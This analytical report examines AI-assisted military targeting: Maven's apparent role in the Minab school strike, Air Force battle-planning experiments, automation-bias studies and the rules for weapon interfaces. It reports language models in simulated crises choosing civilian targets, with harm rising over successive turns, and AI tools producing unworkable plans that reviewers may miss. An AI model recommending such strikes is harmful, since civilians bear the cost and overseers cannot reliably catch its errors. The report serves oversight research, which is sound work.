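It is also unclear how many of the targets came from software. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti reports that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it already knew about. Both accounts could be right if the software largely selected and ranked sites that people had already put on a list.

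Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no measurement of that time. His warning is more plausible for launchers that the military discovered during the campaign than for the 1,450 industrial targets in the White House's count, which were stationary.

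### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school also got its own entrance.

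The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the military's official database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites US officials who said that the bombing of Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on 28 February. The school in Minab announced that it was closing, and teachers stayed with the children until their parents could fetch them. A teacher who survived said that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, but the provincial governor put the attack at 10:45. Many parents had received half an hour's notice or less.

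Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. Early Iranian reports gave a total of 168.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the analyst's note never reached the commanders. Other reports attribute the strike to warnings that the military ignored, and a letter from Senator Kaine's office to the defence secretary states that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded". If the newspaper is right, the military failed to connect its databases, which calls for a different remedy than if someone had read the warning and dismissed it.

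The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds, citing CNN's reporting, that analysts were unable to update all the information before the strikes began. The military had had years to correct this one entry, but it seems to have lacked enough people to work through the whole list.

### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon has not published its findings. On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike. Four days later, Reuters (2026) reported that the people who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence, and The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had yet to establish why, or who had failed to verify it. By June the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars.

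An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Slow discovery therefore does not seem to explain the delay in releasing the findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections, and the findings were still secret on 26 November.

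Accounts of the cause therefore rely mainly on anonymous officials. After the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, the Pentagon published its investigation the same year.

Maven's role in the strike is disputed. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake. Software could have compared old and new satellite images, and even an internet search would have found the school. But Albergotti wrote that reviewers normally asked for a computer comparison only after noticing something odd, which they were unlikely to do without the comparison.

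In October Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven in the Minab strike, citing people involved in the military's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the report. According to Bloomberg, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven included it in its recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg also reported that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Civilian harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

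These reports are consistent about the original error, which people made and left in the database, but they differ on whether the software then made it harder to catch. A planner who opens an old record may wonder how old it is, but the same record looks more current when it appears as a new recommendation.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If Maven correctly processed a wrong entry, the company may be right in the same sense that Aegis worked correctly on the Vincennes. But the screen may still not have given anyone a reasonable chance to notice the error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

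David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. That is likely, but the software could still be at fault, because a person can approve a strike on a school in good faith if every screen labels the building a naval facility.

### Whether a date on the screen would have helped

The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old. Displaying its age next to the target might have led a planner to look more carefully and ask for a new picture.

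A date on the image would not have fully solved the problem, though. The wall was at least three years old by 2019, so imagery from that year would already have shown it. The database description was older than the image and no longer matched it. The date would have revealed that mismatch only if someone also knew when the description was written and compared the two dates.

Planners needed the date of the newest evidence about what the building was for. A "last reviewed" field might have shown a recent date and made them more confident, because staff had repeatedly revalidated the building as a target.

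Planners may also stop noticing a warning that appears too often. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data was 10 or 20 years old. If 800 of 1,000 targets carried an age warning, planners would probably learn to click past it.

Checking the database against other sources would allow a more selective warning. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. A school listed at the site of a supposed naval facility is a much rarer and more alarming sign than an old photograph. The analyst's 2019 note would have been an even better basis for a warning, but Maven could have displayed it only if someone had connected Maven to the tool that held it.

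Someone also has to act on the warning. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 167 person-hours, which four people on duty around the clock could complete in 48 hours. That was feasible for the first day's strikes if recent images were available. Updating every entry on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades would have taken far longer.

Target vetting, a military procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A better warning would have depended on this shrinking group of specialists.

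Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This seems a good use of AI, because comparing thousands of records with recent images is tedious for people. Central Command could show whether the new checks work by publishing how many wrong entries they have found.

### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

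One school cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi looked for a broader pattern in Somalia, in an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, after the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes for more than a decade. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased with Maven's introduction and no evidence that the software had reduced it.

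This does not establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without them. A larger number of strikes, looser rules or a change in targets could also have raised the toll. Somalia was one of Maven's first deployments, so the result may be weak evidence about the software that Central Command used in Iran eight years later. The analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that experience has already shown AI to make strikes safer for civilians.

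Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home. The friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had apparently detected the vehicle correctly, but if Barakat was telling the truth, the commander did not know who was in it.

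### Where the saved time goes

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the Iran war, said in March that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". On this view, the software does the searching and sorting, so people have more time to think.

Some of the time savings clearly helped. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). An aircrew that learns of a threat 20 or 30 minutes earlier has more time to decide how to respond.

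By contrast, Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to produce as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

A simple example shows how both outcomes can come from the same software. Suppose an analyst needs 50 minutes to gather information about a target and 10 minutes to judge it, and the software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes. The commander can then choose between three uses of the saving:

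| Use of the saved time | Targets per analyst per hour | Judgement time per target |
|---|---|---|
| More careful checks | 1 | 55 minutes |
| More targets | 4 | 10 minutes |
| Fewer staff, with one analyst replacing four | 4 | 10 minutes |

The public evidence mostly suggests that the military has used Maven to handle more targets with fewer staff. The 18th Airborne Corps's best-known result is the reduction from 2,000 people to 20, and it measures its goal in decisions per hour. In Iran, the military struck 1,000 targets in a day, at a time when its civilian-harm teams had lost staff. But nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target before and after Maven, so it is still unclear whether they now spend less.

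Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for software features to prevent it and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies the existing process can repeat such errors faster.

Such errors predate Maven's use in Iran. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The paper is right to hold the Pentagon responsible, but the Pentagon also chooses how to use its software, so the software's design still matters.

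Witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab case supports their concern about approval more clearly than the concern about speed. The building apparently passed several human reviews over the years, and slower reviewers with the same records might have approved it too.

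More time would have helped only if staff had used it to obtain new evidence. The demand for speed also became harder to justify as the war went on. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the fighting continued.

Armies could keep much of Maven's efficiency and still check each target more thoroughly. A cell of 200 people would be a tenth the size of the 2003 cell and would have ten times the person-hours per target of a cell of 20.

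## Experiments on how well people judge AI advice

Adding reviewers prevents mistakes only if they can tell good advice from bad. In its DASH experiments, the US Air Force compared battle plans made by software with plans made by its own crews, and some of the software's plans would not have worked. Other researchers have given people right and wrong advice about aircraft and recorded how often they followed it.

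### Battle plans in eight seconds

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, software companies and a team of military programmers spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and decide how to deal with each target. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated battle.

In the first round, in April 2025, battle managers worked out which actions against an object were possible, permitted and desirable, an early step in planning. They did one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the software. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, an official account, reported that decisions took a seventh of the time with the software and that the software made errors about as often as people did. Because the crews used the software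 second, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

In the July 2025 experiment, crews and software chose weapons for given targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, as saying that crews took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

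General Claude added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he cites a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

The official account is more positive. It says that the software was about as accurate as the crews, and that a single change to one tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts can be right, because crews make mistakes too. But even after that change, up to one recommendation in ten would have been invalid.

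The third round, in September 2025, added crews from Canada and Britain and a wider range of problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the crews, who took about 19 minutes. The article does not define that phrase or identify who judged the plans.

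The comparison also favours the software, because it sets the best of several tools against the crews as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, gave other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company with the best tool had reformatted the briefing data so that its software could read it. The crews had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to remember, and organisers deliberately put them under stress.

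The simulation could not fully represent weather either, so organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed errors like the one involving the infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools, one that identified objects, one that matched them with suitable forces and one that produced plans. A battle manager said crews could now finish five or six tasks in the time that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force was still analysing the data.

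Linking tools can compound their errors. If each tool is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the plan, the share of sound plans is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

If the first tool misidentifies an object, the plan for attacking it could still be excellent in other respects, so a reviewer who sees only the final plan may also have no sign of the error.

Another round followed in July 2026. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no error rates. In it, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These problems are more realistic, but they will make it harder to score a plan as right or wrong.

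### Who could have noticed an unworkable plan

Nobody could have read 6,000 solutions in an hour, at 0.6 seconds each, but a battle manager only has to check the plan they intend to use. With 20 problems an hour, one person has three minutes per problem.

Whether three minutes is enough depends mostly on what the person knows. Someone familiar with the infrared weapon who has just looked at the forecast could spot the problem in seconds, while a person who does not know how the weapon finds its target could study the plan for an hour and still approve it.

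The July 2025 simulation included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that one battle manager, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also valued the software because it could suggest options he would not have thought of, though he would have found those suggestions the hardest to check.

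The crews' own score of 48% in September suggests a similar difficulty. Ohlund said that people often forgot or misremembered the briefing under pressure. A battle manager who forgets a missile's limits while writing a plan will probably also miss the mistake in a plan that software wrote. An interface could help by showing the weapon's sensor type next to the cloud cover, so that the check no longer depends on memory.

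Some tools ranked their plans, which saves the operator from reading them all. However, software that ignores clouds when making plans will probably ignore them when ranking plans too, so it can put an unworkable plan first. The other nine plans may have the same flaw, in which case their agreement is no better as evidence than agreement between Patriot radars that were interfering with one another.

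General Claude concluded that a person must stay in the loop for the foreseeable future. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, proposed limiting the software to narrow tasks. Operators would then have "a fairly good intuition" for what the results should look like, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Limiting the software this way would make errors easier to notice, but would exclude some of the unfamiliar options that Mucheberger found useful.

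One can reasonably argue against relying on human review at all. If the figures of 97% and 48% held in a real war, a commander would do better to accept every plan from the best tool than to rely on an exhausted crew. A reviewer might even make things worse by rejecting good plans. To settle this, the Air Force would need to report how often crews accepted unworkable plans and how often they rejected workable ones. The official accounts give neither figure.

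### Language models as military advisers

A plan can also be workable but unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose the actions of warring nations over several turns. All three models tested, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini averaged 0.90.

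The study used general-purpose models that nobody had adapted for military use, and newer models have since overtaken them. No human reviewed the tested models' choices, so the study does not show how many of the civilian strikes a military lawyer would have stopped. It does suggest that the choice of model could greatly affect how many such mistakes reach the reviewer.

The models' proposals also became more harmful to civilians as a crisis went on. Drinkall's average score for simulated civilian casualties rose 68%, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A reviewer who compared each proposal only with the one before might not notice the gradual change. A display of the trend since the start of the crisis would make it much easier to see.

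Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, studied an experimental planning system called COA-GPT and worries in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that staff will rely too much on whatever software can count. In the Vietnam War, American leaders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. Units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and only 2% of American commanders later called the count an effective measure.

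A score for a plan's viability could mislead in the same way if it covers fuel, range and timing but not how the enemy will react. A reviewer who trusts the score may then spend less time considering the enemy's reaction, which the software cannot predict.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The DASH accounts measure the quality of the AI's advice better than they measure how people respond to it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied people's responses in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

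Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its answer, and the participant could keep or change theirs.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. They also randomised whether the advice was right, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

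People with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI's advice most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after receiving it was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The drop at the upper end is less certain than the rise, because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

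Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair substitute for soldiers in this task because fairly junior personnel would do it, and they see no reason to expect those personnel to do it differently. The practice rounds cast doubt on this argument, because participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right (53%), close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice, while a trained operator has more reason to stick with their own judgement.

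### Cadets at West Point

Three years after the original survey, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% right and the civilians 52%.

The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may help. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who did well when practising changed their answers less. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

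The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was labelled as extensively tested, but the label made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but this could not make them more accurate, because the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Real armies have the same problem if their testing is poor. Israeli officers, for example, reportedly trusted Lavender because of a sample check, but it is unclear what counted as a correct result in that check. Labeling a system "tested" helps a reviewer only if the test covered the kind of case they are reviewing.

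West Point cadets resemble the future users of these systems more than the general public does, but they were students answering a 12-minute survey. They were in no danger, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Identifying an aircraft by its shape is also much simpler than judging a battle plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always apply to another, and experimental results may not either.

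### Thirty missed errors in a thousand

A simple example shows how much a review can achieve. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the errors. The number that get through is

50 × (1 − 0.4) = 30

The review is worth having because it stops 20 mistakes, but a commander who hears that a person checked every recommendation may not realise that most of the errors remain. The 40% figure is only an illustration. An army could measure its own reviewers' rate, for example by planting known errors among real recommendations.

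Reviewers also reject good recommendations. If this reviewer wrongly rejects 4% of the 950 correct ones, that adds 38 rejections, for a total of 58. Only 20 of the 58, about a third, will be justified.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite USS Vincennes as an example, stating that the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct identification of the airliner. But Aegis left identification to the crew, so they had no such advice to reject.

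### Explanations and confidence scores

Designers often try to help reviewers by having the software explain its advice. If explanations raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 70%, 15 of 50 errors would get through. If they made reviewers more compliant and the share fell to 20%, 40 would get through.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically and verify the AI's advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

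In the July 2025 DASH round, some tools gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reported that this made battle managers more confident. Their greater confidence does not establish that they caught more errors. The reasons given for the infrared weapon might be that the aircraft is nearby and the warhead suits the target. Both could be true and would reassure the battle manager, even if the clouds made the weapon useless.

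A better explanation would list what the software had left out. A warning such as "Weather not considered" is less persuasive than a paragraph of good reasons, but the reviewer would know from it what to check. Developers could include the warning only if they knew about the gap.

The aircraft experiments provide only indirect evidence about confidence scores. The labels in those experiments described how well tested the adviser was in general, whereas a score indicates the software's confidence in a single recommendation.

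In principle, a good score could help a lot. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes to check the 1,000 recommendations, or one minute for each. If the software marks 200 of them as doubtful and those contain 40 of the 50 errors, the team could divide its time like this:

| Recommendations | Errors among them | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 marked doubtful | 40 | 4 minutes | 800 minutes |
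| 800 others | 10 | 15 seconds | 200 minutes |

The team now has four times as long to review the recommendations that contain most of the errors. But this helps only when the software gives its mistaken recommendations low confidence scores. Software that ignores the weather will give an infrared weapon the same high score on a cloudy day as on a clear one, which would leave the reviewer 15 seconds to find the mistake.

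### Why better software can be harder to check

People usually have fewer errors to catch when software is more accurate, but they may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that errors become rare. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each recommendation checks ten an hour. If 50 in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer gets a wrong one about every two hours. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, the gap is about ten hours, so the reviewer could easily work a whole shift without seeing one.

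Reviewers also learn that their objections are usually mistaken. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly rejects 4% of correct recommendations would object about 44 times and be right only four times. Most people with that record would start to defer to the software, which would usually be the correct choice.

The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. Suppose 20 of the original 50 errors are obvious and 30 are subtle, and the reviewer catches only the obvious ones. If developers then fix those 20, the software's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, but the same 30 errors still get through. The reviewer's catch rate falls from 40% to zero, even though they are working just as carefully.

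More accurate software can still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if it makes the reviewer less careful. Suppose the software makes 50 errors and the reviewer catches 40% of them, so 30 get through. If the software improves to 10 errors, at most 10 can get through, even if the reviewer catches none. A smaller improvement can make things worse. If the software still makes 40 errors and the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, 32 get through.

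A large improvement in accuracy can also let more errors through if commanders use it to justify more recommendations. Software that makes 10 errors per 1,000 recommendations again produces 50 errors if it makes 5,000 recommendations. If reviewers now catch only 10% of those errors, 45 get through, 50% more than with the less accurate software.

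## What weapons rules and design guidance ask of the interface

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, includes a rule about weapon interfaces. International talks in Geneva have produced vaguer language. Neither clearly covers software that only gives advice, such as Lavender or Maven.

### The American interface clause

The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), begins with a general requirement. The design of a weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". A more specific clause sets three requirements for the interface, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets:

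- It must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform.
- It must provide "transparent feedback on system status".
- It must provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions".

The clause applies to autonomous weapons and also to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the targets that an operator has selected.

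Some of the accidents described earlier involved failures of this kind. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 apparently did not realise that one of them would then fire by itself. An interface that met the first requirement would have made that clear. The crew of USS Gettysburg lacked information about system status, because they did not know that their identification equipment had failed. That accident happened almost two years after the Pentagon issued the current text, so the rule evidently did not ensure that every crew learned of such faults.

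The clause fits the USS Vincennes case less well. An airliner's altitude is not system status, and the operators knew how to read it off their consoles. A ship's displays could therefore meet all three requirements and still leave the most useful fact about the target off the captain's screen. Arguably, the captain could not make an "informed" decision without that fact, but testers would have little specific to check for in such a general requirement.

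The clause also sets no minimum decision time and no limit on targets per operator, so four reviewers could still receive 400 nominations an hour, even on a perfectly clear display.

### How the Pentagon checks an interface

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be tested in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. When developers later change the software, testers have to check that critical safety features still work. The section on testing does not mention interfaces, although a test with ordinary crews could easily expose a bad one. Such a test helps only if someone acts on the result. Tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for missiles, but the Army did not fix the problem.

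Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the second review, they must verify that the interface meets the three requirements and that tests or exercises have shown that operators can exercise appropriate judgement with it. The directive does not specify how many operators should take part, how busy they should be or what counts as a pass.

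Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Patriot and Aegis seem to fall into the second group when they defend bases and ships against missiles. The interface clause would still apply to them, but it would be enforced only through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons. The exemption makes sense for familiar defences that have to react quickly, but their operators have the least time to make up for a poor display.

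The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a loophole, and cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. That statement is seven years old, so it is weak evidence about current practice.

### The revision that the White House ordered

As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

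The memorandum is mainly meant to speed up the adoption of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary. A clause on interfaces would be one way to achieve this, but the memorandum does not mention interfaces.

A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or restricted operators' judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee had just approved its own rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that these emphasise human judgement but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

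NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require that, since it permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. If the new version required a person in the loop for every engagement, Patriot crews could no longer use automatic mode.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

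The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular types of weapon. Since 2017 a group of government experts has met formally under the treaty to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2019 the group adopted guiding principles by consensus, and principle (c) deals with human-machine interaction.

Under principle (c), which Puscas quotes, this interaction "may take various forms" and can occur at different stages of a weapon's life. It should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law, in particular the laws of war. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on the circumstances and the characteristics of the weapon as a whole.

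This is broad enough to include decisions that people make years before an attack. A state could argue that its engineers had exercised control by building a missile that homes in only on radars. On that reading, a weapon might comply even if no one had a display to watch during the attack.

The group's discussions in 2020 were more specific. The chair's summary proposed that an operator or commander should exercise judgement by limiting a weapon's tasks, target types, how long it operates and where it can move. The group's report for that year added that effective control need not mean direct, manual control. A commander sets most of these limits beforehand, so they reduce what an operator has to supervise but do not specify what the operator should see.

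According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the group has since moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Letting the requirement vary makes sense, because a ship under missile attack and an air force choosing buildings in a city need different kinds of supervision. But states can disagree about what is appropriate, as they can about the "appropriate levels" in the American directive, and the phrase gives engineers no guidance on what to put on a screen.

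In November 2026 the treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push for a binding agreement, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Jurist, a legal news site, reported that the conference could not authorise treaty negotiations because its decisions require consensus and the United States, Russia and others were opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient.

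The conference instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only then will states decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

The draft could include a requirement for interfaces, whatever its legal form. The American clause would be an obvious model because the United States already applies it to its own weapons and would find it awkward to call the content unreasonable.

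### Why advisory software may fall outside

The Geneva principles concern weapons, and the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that select and engage targets by themselves. Puscas points out that a weapon that uses machine learning to identify a target is not autonomous if an operator then decides whether to attack. Headquarters software that does not fire weapons is even further from the definition.

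The American directive is broader. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank those already selected, but the directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The interface clause therefore applies when an algorithm marks a vehicle as a possible target on a tank gunner's screen, but it may not apply when the same algorithm marks that vehicle on an analyst's screen in a headquarters, even though a mistake could kill the same people.

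Just Security, a law and policy site, argued in July 2026 that the pending update should tighten the directive's definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, goes further and would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that officials still think of autonomous weapons as drones or missiles, although the software commanding the drones increasingly makes the important decisions.

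That would cover a program that assigned drones to targets and launched them. It would still leave out Lavender and Maven, because a person approves each target, and an approval of 20 seconds would be enough. Militaries could avoid the rules for autonomous weapons by adding a brief approval that changed nothing in practice.

Some rules do apply to advisory software. The laws of war apply to any attack, whatever advice the commander received, but they do not regulate the display. The White House memorandum requires all AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, and it also ordered a separate policy on how those agencies govern AI.

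The simplest remedy would be to apply the interface clause, with some adjustment, to any software whose output can lead to an attack. For advisory software, feedback on status should include the age of the data and any missing sources. Besides a procedure for switching the software off, operators would need a way to withdraw targets it had already recommended, which would otherwise remain on other people's lists.

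### Usability, training and dashboards

In the UN institute's 2022 report, Puscas argues that an interface is an effective means of control only if operators have had adequate training and the interface is highly usable, meaning that they can achieve their goals with it. Both conditions become harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous, because the interfaces and the training also become more complex.

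The report discusses human-centred and interaction-centred design. Human-centred design starts with the people who will use the system. Designers study their tasks and abilities, let them try prototypes and then revise the prototypes. Interaction-centred design starts with the work the person and the machine do together, including what information each needs about the other and how they hand tasks back and forth.

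For Patriot, a human-centred designer might watch crews at work, see them struggle to open the flight data tab, and put the speed next to the missile symbol. An interaction-centred designer might ask what happens when the crew thinks the system is in a different mode from the one it is in, and add a warning that a launcher will fire as soon as it is ready. The approaches overlap, and a good team would probably find both problems.

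Puscas reports that researchers increasingly treat people and AI as a team. One drawback is that people may credit an AI teammate with motives it does not have. Hepworth and colleagues, who favour this approach, give the example of a supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon's sergeant because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to familiar data when selecting whom to follow. Soldiers might conclude that the vehicle had bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a military dog.

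Training is especially difficult when a system keeps learning in service, because the operators' understanding of it goes out of date. Suppose a crew learns that its software often mistakes water tankers for rocket launchers. An update fixes this, but the software now mistakes some buses for launchers. A crew unaware of the change will still check for tankers but not for buses. The American directive requires periodic reviews of training but sets no deadline for retraining crews after an update.

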